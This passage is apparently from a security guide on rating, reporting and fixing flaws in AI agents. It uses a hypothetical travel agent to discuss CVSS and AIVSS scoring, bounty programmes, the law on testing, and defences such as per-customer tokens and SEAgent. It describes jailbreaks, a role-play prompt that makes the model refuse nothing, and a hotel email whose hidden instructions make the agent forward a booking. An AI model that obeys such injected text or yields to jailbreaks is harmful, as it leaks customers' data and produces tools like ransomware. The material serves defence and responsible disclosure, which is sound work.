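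The new score is 8.6. Availability stays at None because the agent does not have permission to delete bookings and the system keeps running, although a traveller could still arrive at the airport to find their flight moved.

Being able to rewrite every customer's bookings, rather than only read them, added 1.5 points to the score. Changing "privileges required" from Low to None in the read-only case added 1.6. A disagreement about how easily people can sign up can therefore change the score slightly more than the ability to rewrite bookings does, which is a good reason to look at the vectors before comparing two scores. Microsoft's table, by contrast, would put both versions of the travel agent in the Critical row.

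CVSS also leaves out facts that matter a great deal to the company. FIRST lists the number of affected customers, the money lost and any regulatory requirements as outside its scope, so a firm with 200 bookings and one with two million could get the same 7.1. Barlow similarly says that an identical flaw in a bank and an entertainment app can have the same score but lead to very different losses. A company can consider these facts separately from the score when it decides what to fix first.

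### Attacks that work only sometimes

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so a request for booking 4022 might fail four times and then succeed. Palo Alto's attack on the 88 wallets worked on the fifth attempt. CVSS has no good place to record the need for repeated attempts. FIRST says the attack complexity metric doesn't cover how much time or how many attempts an attacker needs.

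The closest fit for an unreliable jailbreak is the "attack requirements" metric. An analyst can set it to Present when success depends on conditions outside the attacker's full control, so that the attacker may have to try several times. FIRST's example is a race condition, in which an attack works only if two events in a program happen in the right order. An unreliable jailbreak is similar enough that Present, which lowers the score, seems defensible. But the metric has only two values, so a prompt that works one time in five gets the same value as one that works one time in five thousand.

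How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone looking for one person's itinerary needs only one success and can keep asking until the company notices. Someone who wants all 10,000 bookings and needs five attempts for each would have to send about 50,000 messages, and even a modest limit on messages per account would make that difficult. If the travel company has set its own limits, they belong in the "environmental" metrics, which an organisation uses to adjust a score to its own circumstances.

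The simplest solution is to report the success rate next to the score, for example "7.1, in 4 of 20 attempts". The researcher should include failed attempts in the total and say whether all the attempts used the same wording.

### Two flaws in agent software

CVSS assumes that a flaw has the same reasonable worst case wherever people use the software. That worst case is hard to estimate for software that companies use to build agents, because one company may connect its agent to a weather service and another to its payment system. In the summer of 2026, AWS and Google each disclosed a flaw in this kind of software.

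AWS, Amazon's cloud business, found a flaw in the Bedrock AgentCore harness, a service that runs agents for customers. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), a bulletin from 4 August, describes how a logged-in user could run an agent's tools without the request going through the model, and so avoid the security controls that came with that step. By then, AWS had fixed the service for all customers.

Google's flaw was in its Agent Development Kit, a set of software components for building agents. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published it on 29 July. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an attacker who could tamper with an agent's session history could forge the confirmation required before a tool ran. The kit also didn't check whether the tool belonged to that agent.

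Neither attack needs a jailbreak. Perfect refusals by AWS's model would have made no difference, because the model never received the request. A success rate against the model's safeguards would be meaningless here, but CVSS works as usual because it rates what the attacker can reach.

The two companies made very different assumptions about that reach. This table compares Google's assessment with the AWS vector from INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), a page from Spain's cybersecurity institute, and the score from OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026).

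| | AWS harness | Google kit |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges required | Low | None |
| Damage to the vulnerable system | High for confidentiality and integrity, none for availability | High for all three |
| Damage to subsequent systems | None | High for all three |
| Published score | 8.6 (High) | 9.3 (Critical) |

The AWS vector is the same as the one for the travel agent with editing rights. Google's 9.3 isn't directly comparable, because it includes a threat metric that lowers the score when the exploit is only a proof of concept. Without that metric, Google's score would be 10.0. Scores also depend on the CVSS version, so they are hard to use without both the version and the vector. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), from Croatia's national response team, gives the AWS flaw 8.1 under the older version 3.1.

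The AWS and Google ratings differ partly because the flaws differ. The AWS attacker needed an account, while the Google attacker needed a way to tamper with the session history. That sounds like a substantial obstacle, but Google recorded no privilege or attack requirements.

The rest of the gap comes from guesses about what tools other people's agents have. AWS stresses that the damage was limited to what each harness's tools could do, and that a harness with no tools could run nothing. It scored no damage beyond the vulnerable system, which may be right for an agent that only searches a company's own records but is too low for one that can send money or change settings in another company's software. Google assumed the worst on every damage metric, which is too high for an agent that only checks the weather. FIRST asks for the reasonable worst case, so Google's approach to subsequent systems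 seems closer to the rules, even if complete loss on every metric is an extreme assumption.

A company that uses such software therefore has to rescore the flaw for its own agent. Suppose the travel company ran its agent on the AWS harness before the fix. If the agent's only tool returned the logged-in customer's own booking, an attacker would have gained nothing new by calling it directly. If the agent also had a tool that refunded any amount up to the price of a ticket, the attacker could have called it without persuading the model.

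### What AIVSS adds

OWASP's AIVSS project tries to include the agent's powers in the score itself. The latest version, 0.8, dates from 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. In the middle of the year, the security company Spektion still described 0.8 as the current version and the system as early-stage.

OWASP starts from the CVSS 4.0 base score and treats the distance between it and 10 as room for extra risk. The more freedom the agent has, the more of that room the formula fills:

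U = (10 − C) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS = (C + U) × M

C is the CVSS score and U is the increase due to the agent. F is the sum of ten factors, each of which the assessor scores as 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 if the safeguards are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

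The travel agent with editing rights has a C of 8.6. It scores 1 for autonomy because it changes bookings without staff approval, 1 for taking instructions in ordinary language and 1 for behaving unpredictably. It scores 0.5 each for its limited set of tools, its narrow use of context, its incomplete logs and a memory that lasts for one conversation. It scores 0 for changing identity, working with other agents and modifying itself, so F is 5. With a working demonstration and weak safeguards, U is 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 0.7. The final score is 9.3, which moves the leak from High to Critical.

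The zero for identity is odd. The travel agent leaks bookings because it uses one account with access to all of them, yet OWASP gives the lowest score to an agent with one fixed service account and a higher score to an agent that can take on different users' roles. An agent that took on each customer's identity before querying the database would score higher on this factor, even though it would be much safer. However, the safer agent wouldn't have this flaw, so there would be no CVSS score to increase.

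AIVSS doesn't solve the problem of unreliable attacks either. OWASP acknowledges that an agent's unpredictability makes risk probabilistic, but the formula has no term for how often an attack succeeds. Unpredictable behaviour can only raise the score, so an agent that leaks a booking once in a hundred attempts could get a higher rating than an otherwise identical agent that leaks it every time.

The scores also tend to bunch at the top. Eight of OWASP's worked examples have CVSS scores from 5.8 to 9.4, spanning three severity bands. After the increase, seven of the eight are Critical and the other is 8.9. The score for one of the seven, in which an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session, rises from 8.7 to 9.7. OWASP warns that the scores only indicate an order, so people shouldn't average them or treat a 9.7 as worse than a 9.4. By that advice, seven quite different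 problems are equally urgent, so a team with time to fix only two would have to choose on other grounds.

If the assessor rates the safeguards as strong, the score is multiplied by 0.67, so even a 10 falls to 6.7, or Medium. OWASP asks for evidence that the safeguards work under realistic conditions and uses "weak" as the default, which should discourage overly optimistic scoring. It says 0.67 is a provisional figure that the project's members agreed on and that still needs testing against real deployments.

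Hughes would like the AIVSS project to take over rating jailbreaks in general, but version 0.8 isn't suitable for forbidden help. Its calculation starts from a CVSS score, and ransomware code in a chat window has none. If an assessor entered a zero, the travel agent's other factors would still produce a 4.9, whether the output was ransomware code or the rude limerick.

The list of factors may be more useful than the total score. When U is much larger than C, OWASP concludes that the agent's freedom is the main source of risk. In its example, a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 ends up at 7.1. A security team using only CVSS would probably leave that flaw until last. The project is also developing a decision-tree method, in which answers to questions about the agent would lead directly to a priority instead of another score.

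## Where to report, and what testing is permitted

A researcher might test whether the travel agent will write ransomware, and whether it will show one customer another customer's booking. The researcher could lose their account with the vendor over the first test, and could be prosecuted over the second if the booking belongs to a stranger. A ransomware result needs to go to the vendor, and a leaked booking to the travel company.

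### Jailbreaking on one's own account

Vendors' terms generally prohibit trying to bypass a model's safeguards, and a vendor can close the account of anyone who does. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. According to the speaker in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, researchers have lost accounts this way, and some also worry that testing a company's models will hurt their chances of getting a job there.

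Anthropic expects Fable 5's classifiers to block bug-bounty work and penetration testing, even when the work is legitimate, because attackers do the same things. A researcher who sends forty variations of a ransomware request will probably trigger the same safeguards as a criminal would.

The travel agent uses the travel company's account with the vendor, so a researcher's repeated ransomware requests would arrive under the company's key, and the vendor might warn or suspend the company. If the researcher knows which model the agent uses, trying the technique on their own account is safer, though the result may differ without the company's system prompt and tools. Testing the agent itself requires permission from both the company and the vendor.

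### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its broadest provision makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed authorized access, and thereby obtain information. Victims can also sue in some circumstances.

The Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of exceeding authorized access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use for work. The Court ruled 6–3 that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, even though his reason for looking was improper. A person exceeds authorized access only by obtaining information from a part of the computer that is off limits to them, such as a closed file or database.

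The ransomware request fits this offence badly because the customer is allowed to use the chat window, and the model writes new text instead of fetching something from a closed part of the computer. Breaking the vendor's terms is mainly a contract matter. A prosecutor might call the vendor's classifier a gate, but would still have to identify information behind it that the customer had no right to obtain. That would be easier if the jailbreak extracted something the vendor keeps secret, such as a model's hidden reasoning.

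Reading booking 4022 is much closer to what the Court described, but the Court expressly left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies count too. If only a sentence in the system prompt keeps customers' data apart, as with Tenable's test agent, either side might win. A defence lawyer could argue that the company's own software returned the record on request, so the gate was up. A prosecutor could answer that the company's ordinary website shows customers only their own bookings, so this customer knew the others were off limits.

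Before *Van Buren*, Kumar, Penney and colleagues applied the CFAA to machine learning in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020). They concluded that the same attack on a model might be illegal in some parts of the United States and legal in others, because courts disagreed about the law. They predicted that the Supreme Court would choose a narrow reading, and thought this would be better for security. They mainly considered attacks such as copying a model or inferring what was in its training data. *Van Buren* resolved much of the disagreement among courts but left open what counts as a gate, the question that matters most for an agent restricted only by its instructions.

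The US Justice Department reduced the risk further in 2022, when it announced that it would no longer seek criminal charges under the CFAA for good-faith security research, CyberScoop reports. The same policy directs prosecutors to charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration, not just a contract or terms of service, divides the computer into separate areas. Whether a system prompt counts as configuration in this sense is debatable, because the company sets it in software but it works only if the model follows it.

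This policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop the travel company from suing, and the department can change it. Its protection also depends on what counts as good faith. *Safe Harbor*, from the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, gives a definition very close to the department's. The researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use the results mainly to improve security. Someone who downloads 10,000 bookings to make a point would have trouble meeting this definition.

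### The United Kingdom

In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access that one knows is unauthorized. Access is unauthorized if the person neither controls that kind of access nor has consent from someone who does. This test is close to asking who could have granted what the person gained, and the answer usually separates unauthorized access from forbidden help. For booking 4022, the travel company, not the vendor, could consent to the access.

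A 1999 House of Lords decision suggests that British courts may care less than American ones about whether a technical barrier exists. An American Express employee could open customers' accounts on the company's system but had permission to use only those assigned to her. The judges held that her permission didn't extend to other accounts of the same kind. By that reasoning, a customer allowed to see one booking has no authority to see the next, even if the agent shows it on request.

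The Act also makes it an offence to make or obtain a tool intending to use it for a computer crime, or to supply one believing that somebody is likely to use it that way. A researcher who gets ransomware from the agent, reports it and deletes it should face little legal risk under this rule. Posting the working file online is riskier. Parliament included no defence for good-faith research when it passed the Act, so the consent of the system's owner matters even more than in the United States.

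### What a safe harbor covers

A safe harbor is a company's promise that it won't take legal action against good-faith researchers, or act against their accounts, if they follow its rules. It provides some of the certainty that the law doesn't. HackerOne offers its clients two standard versions. Its Gold Standard Safe Harbor dates from 2022 and covers research on ordinary websites and software. The Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which HackerOne (2026) announced in January, covers tests of AI systems, including attempts to get around safety measures.

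The second version exists partly because a jailbreak may not count as a security flaw. A researcher who shows that a model will write ransomware hasn't necessarily found a vulnerability in any computer, so a promise that covers only "security research" may not protect them. Companies that adopt the AI version agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized and not to sue over it. They also grant researchers limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and support them if a third party brings a claim over authorized research.

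These promises have gaps that matter for agents. The AI version covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the travel company adopts it, the researcher is protected from that company, but the vendor could still close the researcher's account. If only the vendor adopts it, the researcher still has no permission to test the travel company's database. If the agent attacks an airline from its sandbox, the airline hasn't promised anything, and the travel company's support wouldn't make the attack lawful.

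HackerOne points out that adopting a safe harbor also doesn't widen the scope of a company's reporting programme. A company could display the safe harbor badge while listing its chatbot as out of scope. HackerOne turns on the older safe harbor by default for new programmes, but clients must opt in to the AI version.

Companies also disagree about who decides whether research was in good faith. HackerOne thinks a company shouldn't decide this alone or withdraw protection retroactively. Anthropic promises in its bug-bounty rules of May 2026 not to take legal action against researchers who follow them, but the promise depends on Anthropic's "sole determination" of good faith. Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if the researcher keeps to a list of guidelines, so researchers have good reason to keep a record of how they followed them.

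GitHub, the code-hosting company, is more careful than most about sharing reports with third parties. It may pass on the substance of a report to another affected company, but only after telling the researcher and getting that company's commitment not to take legal action. It shares the researcher's name only with written permission.

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found no major developer of general-purpose AI models that offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. HackerOne's AI version came almost a year later, so companies now have a standard text to adopt, but a researcher still has to check whether a particular company has adopted it.

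### How to prove access with test accounts

A researcher can avoid seeing a stranger's data by using two accounts of their own, A and B, to show that the travel agent leaks bookings. Ideally, the researcher also has the company's permission.

1. From account B, make a cheap, refundable booking and put a random phrase in the notes field, such as "grey heron 7316".
2. Log in to the ordinary website as A and confirm that it won't open B's booking. This provides the baseline.
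3. As A, start a new conversation with the agent and ask for B's booking by its number, without mentioning the phrase.
4. If the agent returns the phrase, save the conversation, write down the time and stop.

The phrase "grey heron 7316" matters because a language model can invent a plausible itinerary but is very unlikely to invent that phrase, so the agent must have read B's record. Repeating the request a few times on the same booking gives a success rate, and using three bookings on test accounts instead of one helps show that the first wasn't an exception. The researcher doesn't need to try neighbouring booking numbers, because the travel company can look up what the agent's database account is allowed to read, which will show how many customers were exposed better than any outside test.

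The same approach works for other attacks. To test whether the agent can edit someone else's booking, the researcher can ask it, as A, to change B's meal preference. To test the hotel email with hidden instructions, the researcher can send the email to B and ask for a summary as B. The hidden text would instruct the agent to forward B's booking to an address the researcher owns. OpenAI's own programme has a similar requirement. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, any victim account must be a test account belonging to the researcher, and the tests must not put real accounts at risk. A March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also requires researchers to target only their own accounts.

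The agent may still return a stranger's record by mistake. In its 2024 rules, OpenAI told researchers to stop testing, report immediately and delete all copies if this happened. Anthropic forbids researchers to keep such data and asks them to mention any accidental access in the report. Because deleting the record removes evidence, the researcher should note the account, the time and the exact request so the company can find the conversation in its logs.

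Test accounts greatly reduce the legal risk, because the researcher has every right to read B's booking. But they don't replace permission or make every experiment safe. Having the agent scan the company's network from its sandbox is risky even if the researcher owns both accounts, because nobody can know beforehand what the scan will reach. That test needs written consent from the travel company, listing the machines that may be scanned.

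In the ransomware case, the equivalent restraint is to stop testing once the output is complete enough to assess. Running the program adds little to a report about forbidden help and could damage real files.

### The vendors' bounty programmes

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all pay for reports of flaws that give access to other people's data. They treat jailbreaks very differently depending on what the jailbreak allows. This table shows their policies as of November 2026, except for the Google row, which uses terms announced in October 2025.

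| Programme | What it accepts | Main gain | Highest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Software flaws, including access beyond one's permissions | Access | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacking another user's agent, and other abuse that causes material harm | Mostly access | $7,500 |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for dangerous biology | Forbidden help | $50,000 |
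| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Changing a victim's account or data, leaking sensitive data, and similar attacks | Access | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Anthropic Bug Bounty | Flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code | Access | Paid |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for dangerous biology | Forbidden help | $35,000 |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak channel | Possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Forbidden help | None announced |

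OpenAI (2026) launched the Safety programme in March for problems that could cause real harm but aren't conventional security flaws. It accepts attacks in which someone else's text takes over a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. If a flaw lets users reach data or features beyond their permissions, OpenAI wants the report sent to the Security programme. Its staff can move reports between the two, so a report sent to the wrong programme should still reach the right one.

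The 50% rule makes sense for OpenAI, whose engineers have to reproduce an attack before they can fix it, but it is a poor measure of danger. If an attacker emails 1,000 people whose agents read the message, and the hidden instructions work 20% of the time, 200 people lose data, yet the attack falls below the threshold. A researcher with such a result should look for conditions that make the attack more reliable, or show that it gives access beyond the attacker's permissions and so belongs with Security.

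OpenAI excludes general jailbreaks from the Safety programme, such as making a model use rude language or give information that anyone can find with a search engine, which would also score zero for uplift. It may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a specific fix. In the 2024 rules, OpenAI explained that model safety problems don't fit a bug bounty well because they aren't discrete flaws.

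Google gives similar reasons. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the company doesn't consider a reward programme the right format for problems with content. It asks people to report them through each product's feedback function and include details such as the model and context, which could help Google find patterns that a single report wouldn't show. Google's 2023 criteria had already ruled out jailbreaks that produce bad content "in your own session".

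The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is persuasive for a rude limerick, which only the person who asked for it will see. It is weaker for ransomware, which later harms people outside the session. Google's 2023 criteria partly addressed this by also excluding anything harmful that other tools could already do. But a feedback button seems an odd place to report the uncommon jailbreak that gives users much more harmful capability than other tools do.

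Google also formally excludes prompt injection, but it accepts attacks that modify a victim's account or leak sensitive information without the user's approval, and an injection can do either. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that changing a victim's account or data is the most serious category. Google apparently wants researchers to report an attack's result as well as the technique used.

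Anthropic and OpenAI make their main exception for biology. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted applicants get a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a version of the latest model with its classifiers. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Reports of privilege escalation and other technical flaws go to a different channel. OpenAI (2026) raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 in July and made its biology programme permanent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) describes the earlier round, in which one prompt had to get answers to all five questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation.

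These exceptions weaken the argument that jailbreaks don't suit bounties. A fixed list of questions gives researchers a clear target and makes success easy to verify, even though the weakness is in a model. The companies seem more concerned about assessing thousands of trivial jailbreaks, which a strict test for one dangerous subject avoids. Both programs require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so a researcher who wants to publish should read the terms before applying.

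Cyber jailbreaks fall between the two kinds of programme. Anthropic opened a HackerOne channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 when it published its draft severity scale. Anthropic's general bug bounty excludes jailbreaks and gives an email address for them instead. The HackerOne channel makes sense for reporting the travel agent's ransomware if the agent runs on Fable 5, and the email address makes sense if it runs on another Claude model.

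The highest payments are for flaws that allow unauthorized access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that an ordinary critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT earns up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. OpenAI also published invented examples of how it calculates payments. According to Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026), a flaw that exposed other people's conversations could earn $171,925, and one that let an attacker take over an account with a single click could earn $51,577.

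Few researchers will receive such sums. DIGIT reported soon after the Safety programme opened that it had paid two rewards averaging $500. Rewards in the Security programme had averaged about $591 over the previous three months. OpenAI has since more than quadrupled the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws, but a typical report will still earn far less than the maximum. Comparing rewards across programmes is also a poor way to judge severity. OpenAI's top reward for a biology jailbreak is higher than its usual maximum for a critical software flaw, partly because it wants specialists to attempt a difficult test.

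### A survey of 264 AI vendors

Most AI companies have much less developed programmes than these three. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, used a list of 264 companies in nine categories of AI products, compiled by the market research firm Gartner. They looked for each company's reporting policy on bug-bounty platforms, in the standard file that websites use to publish security contacts, through web searches, and finally on the company's own website.

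Researchers found no reporting channel for 96 of 264 companies (36%). Of the other 168, only 48 mentioned AI flaws. For these, the researchers recorded which kinds of flaw each policy accepted and excluded. Two researchers independently coded a sample of the text and agreed closely.

| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
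| Authorization | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |

Companies accepted 90% of the flaws they described in traditional security terms, such as data access or system integrity, compared with 27% for jailbreaks. Only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaks, so one company changing its mind would move the jailbreak figure by nine points. That figure describes only those 11 policies, not AI companies in general. Most of the 264 companies had no stated position, and some of those may accept jailbreaks in practice. The company behind the coding tool Cursor, for example, had fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy didn't mention AI.

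The companies excluded AI flaws for mostly practical reasons. Some considered the behaviour normal for a language model, or saw no demonstrable effect on security. Others said researchers couldn't reproduce the problem consistently. Google said that fully preventing jailbreaks might be infeasible. These objections apply much less to a leaked booking, which has an obvious victim and can usually be fixed by conventional means.

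Piao and colleagues also noticed that companies were more likely to accept a flaw described by the security rule it violates. So "One customer can read another customer's booking through the chat agent" is a better title for a report than "Jailbreak of the travel agent", and it is more accurate. The prompt still belongs in the report, but further down.

Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% included a safe harbor, compared with 18% of the rest. The difference probably reflects which companies have mature security teams, and the figures don't show how many of those safe harbors covered jailbreaks. The researchers collected policies until August 2025, so they missed HackerOne's AI version of the safe harbor and OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 changes.

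### When the deployer has to be told

The travel company, rather than any of the vendor programmes, is the right place to report the leak of booking 4022. The flaw is in how the company set up its agent's database account, and only the company can repair it. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that third parties own or operate and refers researchers to the owners' rules. Google warns that it can't authorize tests of partners' systems, even some that carry Google's brand. So even a vendor that welcomes research can't give permission to test its customer's agent.

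The survey probably understates this problem. By its own account, its sample leaves out ordinary companies that put a chatbot on their website, and it reports a preliminary impression that such firms haven't yet addressed AI flaws in their policies. The few examples from the travel business vary a lot. Tripadvisor's policy made attacks on its AI systems ineligible, an exclusion introduced in 2018. Priceline reviewed AI flaws case by case and would pay for those that someone could exploit "in a meaningful way". A researcher who found the same leak at both companies might earn a reward from Priceline but have no clear permission to test at Tripadvisor.

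An exclusion like Tripadvisor's shouldn't stop a researcher from reporting a leak they found by accident. The company still has a duty to protect its customers' data, even if it doesn't pay for the report. But the researcher shouldn't keep testing to strengthen the report, since the safe harbor may not cover attacks on an excluded system.

A researcher can look for the right contact in the places Piao and colleagues searched. If the company has no security contact, its privacy or data protection office is a reasonable second choice, because the leak involves personal data. In the first message, the researcher should say that the agent discloses other customers' bookings and ask for a secure way to send the details. A general support inbox is a bad place to send a working attack, especially if the travel agent also answers that inbox, because the attack would go straight into its prompt. If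 nobody replies, a national incident response team can often reach the company.

The vendor may be able to help with an introduction, since it knows who its customers are. It should be careful about passing on the researcher's identity, and GitHub's practice of first getting a commitment not to take legal action is a good model. If the fault is in an agent software component that many companies use, as with the AWS and Google flaws in the previous section, the researcher has to report it directly to the component's maker.

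Sometimes the researcher needs a jailbreak to reach the data, so both the vendor and the travel company have something to fix. Confidentiality terms can then make it harder to report the problem to both. Anthropic asks researchers not to disclose a vulnerability to third parties until it gives written permission, though they may report similar flaws in other companies' services. Participants in its stricter biology programme need express consent to share any jailbreak they find there, even one Anthropic has already fixed.

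The researcher can usually avoid this conflict by writing two reports. The travel company needs to know that its agent's account can read every booking and that nothing checks which customer is asking. It can confirm and fix both problems without seeing the jailbreak prompt. The vendor needs the prompt and the model's output but not the booking, so the researcher can leave the booking out.

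## Repairing the flaw and deciding when to publish

The travel company and the vendor now each have a report, but they need different repairs. The company can close the leak that exposed booking 4022 by changing how its agent reaches the database. The vendor can block the researcher's ransomware prompt, but some other prompt will probably still work.

| Problem | Who can repair it | Repair | What remains |
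|---|---|---|---|
| A customer reads booking 4022 | The travel company | Give the agent only the current customer's rights | Ordinary bugs in the permission check |
| A hotel email makes the agent forward the customer's own booking | The travel company | Block sensitive actions, or ask the customer first, once the agent has read outside text | Wrongly labelled tools, and customers who approve everything |
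| The agent writes ransomware | The vendor, in part | Retraining, classifiers, monitoring and bans | Prompts that nobody has found yet |
| The agent breaks into an airline's server from its sandbox | The airline for its server, the travel company for the sandbox | Fix the server, and let the sandbox reach only timetable sites | The attack program, which the customer can run elsewhere |

Each party can also help a little with the other's problem. The vendor can train its model to be more resistant to requests for other customers' bookings. The travel company can remove the sandbox, so a customer who gets ransomware code has to run it elsewhere.

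### A credential for one customer

The leak happened because the database checked the agent's rights instead of the customer's. After the repair, a jailbroken request goes like this:

1. The customer with booking 4021 logs in. The company's login server issues a token, a signed piece of data that identifies the customer and soon expires.
2. The software around the model keeps the token. The model never receives it, so no prompt can make the model reveal or alter it.
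3. The customer pastes in a role-play prompt that works perfectly. The model will now refuse nothing, and the customer asks for booking 4022.
4. The model outputs a request to fetch booking 4022.
5. The software attaches the customer's token and sends the request to the database.
6. The database compares the customer number in the token with the owner of booking 4022. They don't match, so it returns an error and no data.
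7. The model tells the customer that it can't find the booking, or invents one.

In a retest, the company can tell a real leak from an invented booking by checking whether the agent's reply contains the random phrase from the researcher's second test account. It should retest with both the jailbreak and a plain request, and confirm that customers can still open their own bookings.

A company can easily get this repair wrong by letting the model fill in the customer number in the fetch tool, because a customer can then talk the model into entering someone else's. The number has to come from the token. The company also has to find other copies of the data, because a check on the bookings table doesn't protect them. For example, a search index of past conversations may contain passport numbers from hundreds of bookings.

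Some agents need wide access. An agent that helps the company's own support staff must be able to open any booking, because the staff can. A staff member who jailbreaks it gains no data they couldn't already see, but an outsider who jailbreaks it through an email it reads might.

### When the customer is the victim

The customer's own token doesn't stop the hidden instructions in the hotel email either. The customer is allowed to read their booking, so the database returns it, and the agent forwards it to the attacker.

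David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A hotel can't send messages from the travel company's system, so the agent shouldn't be able to either while the hotel's email is in its prompt.

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a defence that enforces a similar idea in software outside the model. The deployer first labels each tool by whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive its actions are, and whether outsiders can influence what it returns. While the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of how information has moved between the user, the agents, the tools and the databases. Before each tool call, it checks the path so far against a list of policies. One policy blocks any action of moderate or high sensitivity that changes or executes something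 if unfiltered outside text came earlier in the path. With the right labels, that policy would block the forwarding however the hidden instructions were worded.

The researchers tested SEAgent on two public collections of attacks. They extended the first, InjecAgent, which has 80 tools, with attacks hidden in retrieved documents. The second, AgentDojo, has 74 tools for banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. The researchers compared SEAgent with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence in which a central planner assigns tasks to isolated tools. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

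| Test | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all tasks | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, travel tasks | 10.42% | 1.67% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, poisoned documents that aim at physical harm | 80.00% | 54.55% if the planner reads them, 4.71% if an isolated tool does | 0% |

On the poisoned documents, SEAgent's policies intervened in 79% of cases, close to the 80% in which the undefended agent obeyed the attacker. The zeros therefore seem to come from the policies rather than from the model happening to ignore the attacks.

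Ji and colleagues gave the agents harmless tasks from a set of 214 to measure how much SEAgent interfered with ordinary work. When each task came as a single request, SEAgent did slightly better than the undefended agent on tasks that needed one tool or at least three, and worse on those that needed two (71% correct against 79%). It wrongly blocked two tasks. In both, the agent read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would stop these false alarms but let anyone who edits an article influence those tools.

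The results were worse when Ji and colleagues turned on SEAgent's memory, which selects the parts of earlier conversation that the agent needs. Overall correctness was 68.29%, against 72.97% without the defence, which they call a modest difference. On two-tool tasks, however, correctness fell from 74% to 50%. One-tool tasks took about three times as long and used a third more tokens. The researchers attribute this to the short test conversations, in which the memory's fixed overhead makes up a large share of the total. In a separate test with several agents, checking the policies took less than a hundredth of a second, although the researchers had switched off enforcement for that test. The permission checks therefore seem to add little delay, and a deployer would mainly have to worry about the memory.

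Other drawbacks depend on how people use the agent. Suppose a hotel writes that it has moved a guest's stay to Friday, and the guest asks an AI travel agent to change the flight to match. Outside text would then lead to a change in a booking, as in an attack, so the policy would block it. SEAgent can ask the user instead of blocking the change, but it also offers to allow the same pattern permanently, and a user in a hurry may accept.

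SEAgent doesn't replace the customer's token. A customer who openly asks for booking 4022 sends no outside text through a tool, so no published policy matches, and SEAgent allows any call that no policy forbids. Ji and colleagues argue that keeping each user's history separate deals with malicious users, but they didn't test this. They tested the confused deputy in only one example, in which an untrusted browser agent asked a smart-lock agent to open the front door.

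Somebody also has to write the policies. Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentGuardian* that a trip-planning agent's policy can't list every destination a customer might name. Their software records the agent during a trial period, learns which tool calls and sequences are normal, and then restricts the agent to those. This assumes that nobody attacks the agent during the trial. The learned policy may also let the agent open another customer's booking, because booking numbers 4021 and 4022 fit the same pattern. Telling them apart requires a database that records who owns each booking.

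### Why the vendor can't close the class

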